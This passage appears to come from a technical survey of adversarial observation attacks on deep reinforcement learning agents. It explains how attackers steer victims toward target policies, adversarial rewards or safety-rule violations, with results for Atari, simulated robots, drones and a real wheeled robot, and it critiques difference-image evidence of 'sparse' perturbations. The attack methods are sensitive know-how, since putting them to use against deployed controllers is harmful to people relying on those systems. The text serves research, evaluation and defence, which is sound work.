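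The 20 victims trained for the car task varied widely in how well they resisted, and those that more often chose actions at the limits of the allowed range, −1 or 1, were harder to divert. One possible reason is that extreme actions leave the attacker less room. An attacker that can add or subtract at most 1 can turn an action of 0 into any action in the range, but can lower an action of 1 only as far as 0. This protection would not carry over to attacks on observations, which change the action the victim chooses.

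## Attacks aimed at a whole behaviour or a rule

A target state fixes where the victim ends up, but not what it does on the way or afterwards. An attacker may want to control that behaviour too, for example to make a car ignore the speed limit but otherwise drive normally, or to make a delivery robot take every parcel to the wrong address. Research has covered four such aims: making the victim follow another policy, maximise another reward, behave as a person prefers, or break a stated rule.

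### Four objectives

Let δ now stand for the attacker's whole strategy, which assigns a perturbation $\delta(o)$ to every observation $o$. The perturbations turn the victim's policy π into an attacked policy

$$\pi_\delta(a \mid o) = \pi(a \mid o + \delta(o)), \qquad \|\delta(o)\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } o.$$

To make the victim follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, the attacker minimises the average difference between the two policies over the observations that arise during the attack:

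$$\min_\delta \ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\delta}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\delta(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

To impose another reward $r^A$, the attacker solves

$$\max_\delta \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\delta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^A(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

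An attack that only lowers the victim's return is the special case $r^A = -r$. If the attacker can recognise the behaviour it wants but can't write down a reward for that behaviour, it can learn an estimate $\hat r$ from a person's judgements and use $\hat r$ in place of $r^A$.

To break a rule, the attacker maximises $P_\delta(\varphi)$, the probability under attack that an episode has some property φ, such as "the car eventually collides". A reward can express a simple rule like this one, as in Fan and colleagues' driving adversary, which receives a reward of 1 for a collision. Rules about the order of events, such as "the taxi visits the petrol station and then runs out of fuel", are harder to express because they depend on the past. A reward based on the current state and action can't capture this rule unless the state records where the taxi has been.

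### Copying a policy with one mask per action

In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (2019), Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin compute all their perturbations before the game starts. For each action $a$, they look for a single mask $\eta_a$ that makes the victim choose $a$ whatever is on the screen. During the game, the attacker runs the target policy on the current state and adds the mask for the action that policy selects. The revised version, *CopyCAT* (2020), gave the method its name.

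The attacker changes only the newest frame, because the three older ones are already in the victim's memory. This makes the masks harder to find, since the attacker will have altered those older frames too, and it doesn't know in advance with which masks. Hussenot and colleagues therefore add random noise $u$ to the older frames while they compute each mask:

$$\min_{\eta_a} \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid o_{\text{old}} + u,\ o_{\text{new}} + \eta_a) + \alpha \|\eta_a\|_2^2\big].$$

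The first term is small when the victim is likely to choose $a$, and the second penalises large masks without setting a strict limit on their size. The average covers 25 games played by the victim and 25 by the target policy, because a successful attack takes the victim to states it would not normally visit.

The victim was a DQN agent, and the target policy was Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. With the masks, more than 95% of the victim's actions matched Rainbow's, so the attacker had almost complete control. But the victim's return rose to about Rainbow's level, which made the reward loss negative.

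The masks are visible. The one shown in the paper changes brightness by up to 75 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale. Hussenot and colleagues also computed a new perturbation for every observation, which needed much smaller changes. An untargeted attack with an average change of 0.2 levels was generally enough to make victims play no better than random. Steering DQN to play as well as Rainbow took about 0.5 levels in Air Raid and 1.5 in Space Invaders, so full control required changes several times as large as disruption did. The fast gradient sign method could disrupt the victim but was too imprecise to steer it, and the successful attacks took several gradient steps.

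They then attacked an untrained DQN with random weights. In Space Invaders, perturbations of 2.5 levels raised its return to that of a trained DQN agent, and perturbations of 5 levels raised it to Rainbow's. The network had no skill of its own, but the perturbations made it carry out Rainbow's choices.

### Finding a harmful policy, then forcing it

Rainbow was a convenient target because it already existed. An attacker who wants to do harm usually has to create the target policy first. Qiaoben and colleagues split the attack into two stages:

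1. Train a "deceptive policy" $\pi^-$ in the victim's environment with the reward reversed, so that it learns to collect as little reward as possible.
2. At each step of the attacked game, use projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to those of $\pi^-$.

The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for PPO victims in four simulated robot tasks. The third column gives returns under the better of two untargeted attacks, and the fourth gives returns under attack by a network that learns to output the most damaging perturbation directly.

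| Task | No attack | Untargeted | Learned perturbation | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 1,833 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

The negative return in Walker2d means that the robot moved backwards. An untargeted attack usually makes a robot stumble, while a harmful policy can do damage throughout the episode. On DQN victims in Atari games, the two-stage attack cut the return from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, while the best of the other attacks left returns of 80 and 158. Its advantage almost disappeared against PPO victims in Space Invaders, where it left a return of 166, compared with 172 for the best of the other attacks.

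In the first stage, the deceptive policies for Atari trained for only 1 million steps, compared with 10 or 40 million for the victims, presumably because losing is easier to learn than winning.

The two-stage attack assumes that the victim will keep behaving like $\pi^-$, which Qiaoben and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. Attacks based on the victim's Q-values instead ignore any later attacks. The optimistic assumption is reasonable if the second stage nearly always works. If the second stage often fails, the attacker may use twenty steps to set up a disaster and then fail at the one step needed to cause it.

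Qiaoben and colleagues prove a bound on how far the attacked victim's return can exceed that of $\pi^-$. The bound shrinks as the two policies become more alike but, like Zhang and colleagues' bound, it is too loose to be useful unless they are almost identical. The evidence for the method is therefore the measured returns, which are the right evidence here because this attacker aims to minimise them.

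### Copying recorded behaviour

Both of these attacks compute gradients through the victim's network and need a target policy that can give an action in any situation. Sometimes the attacker has only recordings of the behaviour it wants. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) treats the attack as imitation learning, in which an agent learns to act like the examples it is shown. Here the learning agent is the attacker, and its actions are perturbations.

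Recordings don't cover every situation, so the attacker can't compare policies observation by observation. A common approach in imitation learning is to compare how much time each policy spends in each combination of state and action. If $\rho_\delta$ is this distribution for the attacked victim and $\rho_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution in the recordings, the objective becomes

$$\min_\delta \ D(\rho_\delta,\ \rho_{\text{demo}}),$$

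where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions. The attacker gets credit for leading the victim into situations that resemble the recordings, and also for making it act there as the recordings do.

This "behaviour imitation attack" doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. But the attacker has to interact with the victim during training, since it learns by trying perturbations and observing what the victim does. This is a minor obstacle for someone who can buy a copy of the victim and run it in a simulator, but it may rule out the attack for someone who can access the victim only once it is in service.

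Yamabe and colleagues also prove that a victim's sensitivity to changed observations matters most early in an episode, because an early diversion affects more later steps. Their defence therefore trains the victim to be less sensitive, with more weight on early steps. They describe it as the first defence designed for attacks on behaviour rather than reward.

### Imposing another reward

The oldest attack in this section, from *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018), uses no target policy. It places a second neural network, $g_\theta$, in front of a Pong victim. This network receives the stack of four frames and outputs a perturbation. The two networks form one larger Q-network, $x \mapsto Q(x + g_\theta(x))$, which the attacker trains with the ordinary DQN algorithm on the adversarial reward, updating only $\theta$. After training, computing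 a perturbation requires one forward pass through $g_\theta$ and no gradients.

Tretschk and colleagues used an adversarial reward for Pong, the "centre reward", which is 1 whenever the ball reaches the middle fifth of the opponent's edge, whether or not the opponent's paddle is there. Winning means hitting the ball where the opponent can't reach it, so the two goals require different play. Agents they trained from scratch for the centre reward did poorly at winning.

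They attacked eight victims, running each for 40,000 frames from five random starts. Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 centre points each, because some of their ordinary shots crossed the middle. Under attack, they scored far more, matching agents trained from scratch for the centre reward. Acting through a victim that had learned a different task therefore barely reduced the attacker's score.

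The perturbation budget in this experiment can't be compared with Huang and colleagues' by ε alone, because the two papers scale ε differently. Tretschk and colleagues cap the L2 size at 28,224 × ε, so their main setting of ε = 0.0001 allows a size of 2.82. Huang and colleagues cap it at √28,224 × ε, so their ε of 0.001 allows only 0.168. The smaller ε therefore allows a perturbation about 17 times larger. Tretschk and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations at their main setting are visible.

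They compared their perturbation network with a two-part attack, in which an agent trained for the centre reward chooses an action and the fast gradient sign method is used to try to make the victim take it. Against the five victims they trained themselves, this attack forced 86% to 95% of the actions and collected about as many centre points as the perturbation network. Against three victims trained by OpenAI, it forced only 49% to 61% and collected far fewer points, while the perturbation network still did well.

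A likely reason, which Tretschk and colleagues also suggest, is that the network trains with the victim attached. It can learn which actions it can force and rely on those, while a separately trained policy may depend on actions that the attack fails to force. In Qiaoben and colleagues' experiments, however, a two-stage attack beat a learned perturbation network in three of four tasks. Its second stage took ten gradient steps rather than one, so it may have failed less often. Planning the actions and forcing them separately seems to work well when the forcing is reliable.

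### Learning the aim from a person's preferences

Many behaviours, such as a robot arm waving or a walking robot limping convincingly, are easy to recognise but hard for an attacker to describe with a reward. *RAT* (2025) instead learns the target behaviour from human preferences.

The standard method shows a person pairs of short clips, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and asks which is closer to the desired behaviour. It then fits a reward $\hat r$ so that the model

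$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t \in \sigma_1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)}{\exp \sum_{t \in \sigma_1} \hat r(s_t, a_t) + \exp \sum_{t \in \sigma_2} \hat r(s_t, a_t)}$$

predicts the person's choices. If one clip has a total $\hat r$ that is 2 higher than the other's, the model predicts that the person will prefer it 88% of the time.

*RAT* uses such preferences to train an "intention policy" that shows the desired behaviour, while an adversary learns perturbations that make the victim follow it. This again combines a harmful policy with a way of forcing the victim to follow it, but the harm no longer has to involve the victim's reward.

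It also makes success harder to judge, because the learned reward $\hat r$ is only an estimate. An attacker that optimises it hard may find behaviour that scores well without looking right to anyone, so a high return under $\hat r$ is weak evidence that the attack worked. A better test would be to show new clips of the attacked victim to people who didn't supply the training comparisons.

### Breaking a rule while the return holds up

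Suppose a hospital robot receives a reward of 100 for delivering medicine and loses 1 for every step. It must never enter the isolation ward. From a junction, it can reach its destination in 10 steps by the corridor or 12 through the ward, so the returns are 90 and 88. Without an attack, the robot picks the corridor 99% of the time. One attacker perturbs a single observation, at the junction, and raises the probability of the ward route to 95%. Another makes the robot drive in circles for 20 steps before it continues as usual.

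| Attack | Average return | Reward loss | Probability of entering the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98 | – | 0.01 |
| One perturbation at the junction | 88.10 | 1.88 | 0.95 |
| Driving in circles | 69.98 | 20.00 | 0.01 |

Making the robot drive in circles reduces its return more than ten times as much as the other attack, which lowers it by 2%. However, driving in circles does not break the rule, while the other attack almost always makes the robot break it.

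Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, calculate such probabilities exactly. They write each rule in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how a random process unfolds. The logic has operators for "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U), so $P(F\ \text{ward})$ is the probability that the robot ever enters the ward, and $P(F_{\le 100}\ \text{collision})$ is the probability of a collision within 100 steps.

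The calculation starts from the initial state. The program asks the victim for its action, adds every state to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is a Markov chain, a map of all reachable states with the probability of moving from each to the next. A model checker then computes the probability of the property from the whole map instead of estimating it from sample episodes. Gross and colleagues build a second chain in which the attacker perturbs each state before the victim sees it, and define the property impact as

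$$\mathrm{PI} = \big|P_\delta(\varphi) - P(\varphi)\big|.$$

For the robot at the junction, that is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

Their attack changes only the observation feature with the largest property impact, so it is also as spatially sparse as possible. They compare it with a gradient attack on all the features and with the worst case for the chosen feature. To find the worst case, they list all the actions that allowed changes to that feature could make the victim take in each state, and the model checker selects the most harmful combination.

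| Rule broken | Feature and largest change | Worst case | One-feature attack | All-feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi never finishes its second job, with a passenger on board | Job done, 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | Fuel, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle position, 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable power, 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
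| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The all-feature attack had no effect on either taxi rule, although it alters more of the input. A taxi must pick up a passenger before it can strand one, and an attack that disrupts everything prevents the pickup. Collisions and blackouts don't require the agent to act competently first, and the all-feature attack did better at causing them. Its figures can exceed the worst case because the worst case covers only changes to one feature.

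Gross and colleagues give the probability of a blackout without an attack as 0.2, but this must be a misprint, because no attack could then have an impact above 0.8. The worst-case probability of 0.97 and impact of 0.95 imply a baseline of about 0.02. The collision baseline, given as 0.1, should likewise be about 0.01.

Because the definition uses an absolute value, it doesn't show the direction of the change, so an attack that made a dangerous robot safe would also have a large impact. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, with few enough states to list. For the Atari game Freeway, Gross and colleagues had to build a simplified version with fewer pixels.

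They also tried to protect the taxi by training it for 5,000 more episodes under the attack on the "job done" feature. The impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacking any other feature rose to 1.

### When a higher return means a broken rule

In the hospital example, breaking the rule slightly reduces the robot's reward, but in many tasks breaking a rule increases it. A car that ignores the speed limit, for instance, arrives sooner. Safe reinforcement learning exists because of this conflict between reward and rules. It trains an agent to maximise its reward $J_r$ while keeping the expected safety cost $J_c$ below a limit κ. The cost might be the number of steps spent above the speed limit.

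Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study an attacker that maximises the victim's own reward. If the victim already has the best policy that keeps its cost within the limit κ, any policy with a higher reward must exceed that limit, so an attacker that raises the victim's return makes it break the rule. Liu and colleagues also show that when unsafe behaviour earns more reward than the best safe policy, the safe policy's cost is exactly κ, so any increase in cost is a violation. Their second attacker exploits this by maximising the cost directly.

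The proof requires an optimal victim and a large enough budget, but trained agents aren't quite optimal. Hussenot and colleagues' DQN agent, for example, could have improved without breaking any rule. A negative reward loss can therefore come from an attack that helps the victim or from one that makes it dangerous.

Both of Liu and colleagues' attackers need the victim's own estimates of future reward or cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* replaces these estimates with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment. The attacker uses them to train three models before the attack:

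- a score $\hat c$ that is low for states in the recordings and high for states that a separate learning agent visits but the recordings don't,
- a substitute policy $\hat\pi$, which is that learning agent after training, and
- a model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, 25 rounds of projected gradient descent look for the perturbation that solves

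$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t + \delta))\big).$$

The attacker looks for a false observation that would make the substitute take an action leading to a state that never appears in the safe recordings, then shows that observation to the real victim. None of the models uses labels marking states as safe or unsafe.

The table gives results for a simulated car, which must stay below 10 km/h, and a simulated drone, which must stay within a corridor and below a speed limit. The safety cost is the average number of steps per episode that break the rule.

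| Task | ε | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (MetaDrive) | no attack | 256.5 | 0.01 |
| Car (MetaDrive) | 0.003 | 254.7 | 7.73 |
| Car (MetaDrive) | 0.007 | 246.7 | 11.93 |
| Drone (DroneRun) | no attack | 1,137 | 0.00 |
| Drone (DroneRun) | 0.05 | 829 | 8.68 |
| Drone (DroneRun) | 0.20 | 964 | 256.14 |

At the smallest budget, the car lost 0.7% of its return and broke the speed limit in about eight steps per episode instead of almost none. Even twelve steps above 10 km/h, in an episode of up to 1,001, is a minor violation, so the example mainly shows that return is a poor measure of rule-breaking. The drone's results are more serious. Between the smaller and the larger budget, its reward loss fell from 308 to 173, while its violations rose from 3% of the 300-step episode to 85%. Ranking the two attacks by reward loss would therefore make the one with far fewer violations look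 more harmful.

The attack beat random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 settings (five tasks with three budgets each). But in the drone task at ε = 0.10, it caused 66 violations per episode, while random noise caused 129 in a separate test.

Across 11 pairs of independently trained agents, attacks built from another agent's recordings caused a median of 1.03 times as much cost as attacks built from the victim's own recordings. Keeping a controller's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if anyone publishes recordings of safe behaviour on the same task.

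The paper also includes a test on a real wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software computes from its camera and motion sensors, rather than the camera's input. This assumes that the attacker has already broken into the software.

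### Measures that fit the aim

Reward loss is a sound measure when the attacker wants the victim to score badly. For the other aims, a successful attack can reduce the reward only slightly or even increase it, and reward loss can rank attacks in the wrong order. Each aim therefore needs its own measure and a suitable baseline.

When an attack aims to make the agent copy a target policy, the natural measure is agreement, which is the target-action rate with the target policy choosing the target action at every step. Agreement also needs a baseline without the attack, because two competent agents often choose the same action anyway. High agreement doesn't guarantee the same result. In a Pong game with 1,250 decisions, 95% agreement leaves about 62 different actions, and Sun and colleagues made an agent lose a point by changing only two well-chosen actions. It is safer to report agreement together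 with an outcome, as Hussenot and colleagues did by plotting agreement against return.

For an adversarial reward, the measure is the return $G^A$ that the victim collects under that reward. The unattacked victim supplies the lower reference point, and an agent trained for the adversarial reward supplies the upper one:

$$\text{control} = \frac{G^A_{\text{attacked}} - G^A_{\text{clean}}}{G^A_{\text{trained}} - G^A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

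A value of 0 means the attack achieved nothing, and 1 means the victim achieved the attacker's goal as well as an agent built for that goal would. Tretschk and colleagues didn't calculate this ratio, but they measured all three quantities in it, and their attack would score close to 1. Without the lower reference point, the 100 centre points that their victims collected even when not attacked would have counted as the attacker's success.

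For a rule, the measure is the probability of a violation per episode, with and without the attack. If the total number of violations matters more than whether one occurs, the number of violating steps is more informative, but it depends on how long the episode lasts. In a task where a drone flies in circles, raising the budget of the demonstration-guided attack from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the violations per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Beyond a budget of 0.05, the total violations per episode fell because the drone crashed before it could break the rule many more times. Dividing all violations by all steps flown, and reporting early endings separately, prevents shorter episodes from making the attack look weaker.

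Estimating a violation probability also takes more episodes than estimating a return. Leaving the track in 17 of 19 runs is an 89% failure rate, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 99%. Estimating a low probability takes even more episodes. To show with 95% confidence that a victim breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation, while Atari attack papers often average over five or ten episodes.

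## Difference images: seeing where a perturbation lies

Returns and violation rates measure an attack's effect. To see which parts of an observation the attacker changed, researchers usually draw a difference image, which is the attacked observation minus the clean one. In Pong, it can show whether a perturbation falls on the ball, a paddle or the empty background. But the same perturbation can look dense or sparse depending on how the researcher draws the image.

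### Drawing choices that change the picture

A difference image subtracts the clean observation $o$ from the attacked observation $\tilde{o}$, giving one number per pixel, $\delta_i = \tilde{o}_i - o_i$. Both observations must come from the same step of the same attacked game. At step 200, an attacked game and a clean game have the ball and paddles in different places, so subtracting one from the other would also show those differences.

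Some of the differences are negative, and an ordinary image file can't store negative brightness. Taking absolute values solves this, but the picture then shows only the size of each change, not its direction. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep the direction by drawing a change of −0.01 as black, no change as mid-grey and +0.01 as white. Software that subtracts 8-bit images directly may wrap negative results round, so that 100 − 101 gives 255 and the faintest darkening appears bright white.

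Most perturbations are also too faint to see without amplification. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so an unamplified picture of it is black. Tekgul and colleagues amplify changes 50 times. Many plotting programs instead stretch each picture so that its largest change is white, which makes a perturbation of 0.0003 look as strong as one of 0.3. Stretching can also make a dense perturbation look sparse. If one pixel changes by 0.5 and every other pixel by 0.01, the others appear at 2% of full brightness, which looks black. A threshold that sets small changes to zero has the same effect.

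An Atari observation contains four frames, but a difference image usually shows only one. Tekgul and colleagues tested one attack that adds the same pattern to all four frames and another that adds a different pattern to each. A single-frame image is enough to show the first attack's pattern, but it shows only a quarter of the second attack's perturbation. Averaging the four differences can also hide changes, because +0.01 in one frame cancels −0.01 at the same pixel in another. It is better to show the four difference images side by side.

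The choice of time step also affects what a difference image shows, because a game has hundreds or thousands of steps and in some the perturbation may fall on the ball by chance. The fake ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong picture comes from a single step.

### How advRL-GAN redraws an observation

All of these choices matter for a figure by Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, advRL-GAN, doesn't add a perturbation to the pixels. It turns the observation into a latent code (a list of numbers that summarises it), changes the code, and draws a new observation from the result:

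1. An encoder $F$ turns the clean observation $o$ into a code $F(o)$.
2. The attacker adds a learned vector $v$ to the code.
3. A generator $G$ draws a complete new observation, $\tilde{o} = G(F(o) + v)$, and the victim receives it.

The encoder, the vector and the generator train against a discriminator $D$, a network that learns to distinguish real observations from redrawn ones. This kind of contest between two networks is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The discriminator gives each observation a score, and its training minimises the average of $D(\tilde{o}) - D(o)$, so that real observations score high and redrawn ones low. The other parts minimise

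$$-D(\tilde{o}) + 10\,L_{\text{worst}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{latent}} + 10\,L_{\text{norm}}.$$

The first term favours observations that the discriminator classifies as real. $L_{\text{worst}}$ is meant to make the victim choose its worst action, which Yu and Sun take to be the action to which it assigns the lowest probability. $L_{\text{latent}}$, the KL divergence between the distribution of the changed codes and a standard normal distribution, is meant to keep the redrawn frames natural. $L_{\text{norm}}$ is the L1 distance between $\tilde{o}$ and $o$.

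These losses are computed on one observation at a time. To account for later consequences, the attacker also updates the encoder and the vector after each episode with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more likely if high reward followed them. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. Yu and Sun trained the attack for 800,000 steps against A3C victims on six Atari games. In Pong, the victim went from a near-perfect score to a clear defeat.

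Yu and Sun describe the attack as black-box. It needs the victim's action probabilities, to find the least likely action, and the rewards, but not the victim's weights. The paper doesn't make clear how the generator can be trained to make the worst action more likely without those weights. The attacker would normally need to know how each change to $\tilde{o}$ affects that action's probability, which is a gradient through the victim. The printed formula for $L_{\text{worst}}$ avoids this gradient by taking the logarithm of the attack agent's own output, but that output is a latent code, which doesn't contain a probability for each action.

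### Is the perturbation "sparse and targeted"?

For each of seven attacks in Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command, the figure shows a clean observation, the attacked version and their difference, with red boxes around the perturbed regions. According to Yu and Sun, the attacks that use the sign of the gradient perturb every region in all three games. The Carlini-Wagner attack perturbs the blocks, ball and paddle in Breakout, but the whole image in Pong and Chopper Command. advRL-GAN perturbs the paddle and ball in Breakout, the area of the right paddle in Pong, and a truck in Chopper Command. Yu and Sun conclude that advRL-GAN works "in a sparse and targeted manner" while the other attacks add noise "in random manners".

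"Targeted" here means localised. advRL-GAN is also targeted in the other sense, since $L_{\text{worst}}$ is designed to induce a particular action, but a difference image can't show whether the victim took that action. The target-action rate would show this, but the paper's tables contain only returns and average distances.

The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The difference images show all of the perturbation, or nearly all of it.
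- The frames in the figure are typical of the attack.
- The changes are there because they mislead the victim.
- The marked regions are the ones that matter for the task.

The difference images may not show every change, since the figure has no colour scale and its caption gives no amplification factor. A network that redraws thousands of values will rarely reproduce any of them exactly, so the strict L0 size is probably close to the full length of the observation. If so, "sparse" can only mean that most of the changes are very small, but the paper gives no L0 count at any threshold. The average distance doesn't show how concentrated the changes are. In Pong it is 0.000155 per value, which adds up to 4.4 over an observation of the usual 28,224 values. That total could come from five values changing by almost the full range or from a faint change to all of them.

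The comparison with other attacks is also weaker than it looks. Five of the six are variants of the fast gradient sign method, which fills the image by design, so the pattern isn't random. Even so, the distances suggest that these attacks don't always change every value. With ε = 0.0003 in Breakout, the average change is 0.000195, as expected if about 65% of the values changed by the full ε. The equivalent figure in Pong is 95% to 100%. Breakout's background is black and can't get darker, which may explain the gap. It may also help explain why the Carlini-Wagner perturbation is localised in Breakout but not in Pong, where the background is grey. Carlini-Wagner is the only comparison attack free to concentrate its changes, so the evidence that advRL-GAN is unusually localised comes from two games.

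The figure shows one frame per game for each attack. The caption doesn't explain how Yu and Sun chose these frames, so they may not be typical. It also doesn't explain how they placed the red boxes that mark the perturbed regions. The boxes help the reader find changes, but they don't show how much of the perturbation lies outside them.

The most doubtful premise is that the changes shown in the difference image mislead the victim. The generator redraws the whole observation, so the image mixes the changes that fool the victim with ordinary drawing errors. Such errors are most likely on small moving objects, because a ball covers so few pixels that drawing it wrong barely affects the average loss. A generator that was bad at drawing balls and paddles would therefore produce much the same difference image. Yu and Sun's ablation suggests that these errors can be large. In Pong, a version trained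 without $L_{\text{worst}}$ made average changes more than three times as big but barely hurt the victim's performance. Difference images from that version would have been a useful control.

The ball and paddles clearly matter in Pong, but it is less clear which regions of a difference image matter in Chopper Command. The player flies a helicopter that protects a convoy of trucks, so a perturbation on a truck counts as relevant, but so would one on the helicopter or an enemy aircraft. If researchers decide what is relevant after seeing the perturbation, almost any location can qualify.

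### Scoring a perturbation instead

Two numbers would make the claim testable. For an observation of $n$ values, the share that changes by more than a threshold τ is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[|\delta_i| > \tau\big],$$

and the share of the total change that falls inside an object mask $O$, the set of values belonging to task-relevant objects, is

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} |\delta_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|}.$$

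$S$ measures sparsity and $M$ measures localisation. The four perturbations below apply to an invented frame of 10 by 10 pixels with a four-pixel paddle and a one-pixel ball, so the mask covers 5% of the frame. Each perturbation has the same total change, 1.45.

| Perturbation | Changed at all, S(0) | Changed by more than 0.02, S(0.02) | Inside the mask, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects change by 0.10, everything else by 0.01 | 100% | 5% | 34% |
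| Every pixel changes by 0.0145 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the five object pixels change, by 0.29 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Only five background pixels change, by 0.29 | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Scaling each difference image to its own maximum brightness makes the perturbation in the top row appear as bright objects on a background at 10% of full brightness. It looks much like the perturbation that changes only the objects, although about two thirds of its total change is in the background. The perturbation in the bottom row is sparse but not localised.

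No single threshold is right for every attack. Half a brightness level, about 0.002, is a natural choice because rounding removes smaller changes. But at that threshold a gradient sign attack with ε = 0.001 scores 0%, so one of the densest attacks looks perfectly sparse. Reporting $S$ at several thresholds avoids this.

$M$ needs a baseline, because a perturbation spread evenly over the frame scores the fraction of the frame that the mask covers. If Pong's ball and paddles take up 40 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, an even perturbation scores 0.6%. A perturbation that scored 6% would be ten times as concentrated on the objects, but 94% of its change would still be in the background. Another useful baseline is the score with a mask from a different, randomly chosen frame. If the perturbation follows the ball, it should overlap much more with its own frame's mask than with the random one.

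The researcher should decide which objects are relevant before running the attack, make a separate mask for each of the four stacked frames because the ball is in a different place in each, and average over randomly chosen time steps.

### Who has measured this?

Scores of this kind exist for image classifiers. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) divides the total change in the foreground by the total change in the background, weighting each pixel by the estimated probability that it belongs to the main object. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an attack that limits the perceived difference between images put more of its change in the background than an attack that limits L2. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) avoids relying on selected examples by comparing the average location of perturbations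 with the average location of objects. It reports that most attacks search the whole image regardless of where the content is.

Heshmati and colleagues use an "interpretability score" from *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). It measures how much of a perturbation's norm falls inside a mask of the regions to which the classifier is most sensitive, which need not contain an object. The result also depends on the norm. In the toy example, the top-row perturbation has 34% of its total change inside the object mask, but the L2 norm of that part is 92% of the L2 norm of the whole, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

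No published study of attacks on agents seems to report how much of a perturbation falls inside an object mask. Spatial sparsity is better documented, since Qu and colleagues fix the number of changed pixels in advance. Recent papers still rely on pictures to show where perturbations lie. *CIVA* shows maps of perturbation size for six frames of Crafter, a survival game, and describes its attack as concentrating on "task-relevant regions", but none of its metrics measures overlap with objects. The attack builds every perturbation from 32 patterns that stay fixed throughout the game. Crafter keeps the player at the centre of the view and the inventory at the bottom, so a fixed pattern could cover both without tracking either. Measuring how much each perturbation overlaps with object masks from other frames would reveal this.

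He et al. reran advRL-GAN and visualised its perturbations in Pong and Chopper Command. They found that the perturbed frames look natural despite a large mean squared error. This doesn't show whether the perturbations are sparse, because a few big changes can raise the mean squared error as much as many moderate ones.

A lack of masks is no longer much of an obstacle. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) annotates the task-relevant objects in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman to study what agents attend to. *VLA-Trace* (2026) takes masks from object annotations or the simulator and uses them to black out or paint over the target object, the gripper or the background in a robot's camera image. Either kind of mask could be used to score an attack.

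### Does the location matter?

A high score would show where the changes are, but not that they cause the harm. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) tested this on image classifiers by computing a perturbation for the whole image and keeping only the part inside the object's bounding box, or only the part outside. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with the inside part than with the outside part.

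An attack can still succeed without touching the object. The background part came from an attack that could change the whole image, and the paper suggests that a search confined to the background might do better. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) ran such a search on nine images, leaving every pixel inside the bounding box unchanged. The correct class dropped out of the classifier's top ten guesses for all nine. The sample is very small, but it is enough to show that background changes can work.

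Perturbations can also fool agents without depending on where the objects are. Tekgul and colleagues designed attacks that compute a pattern before the game and add it to every observation, so the pattern can't follow a moving ball. These attacks cut returns by up to 100% in Breakout, Freeway and Pong while changing no value by more than 0.01.

One could split advRL-GAN's perturbation in the same way, playing one set of games with only the changes inside the object mask and another with only the changes outside, and then compare the reward losses. If the changes on the ball and paddle were just drawing errors, removing them would make little difference to the victim's return. Nobody seems to have tried this on an agent yet.

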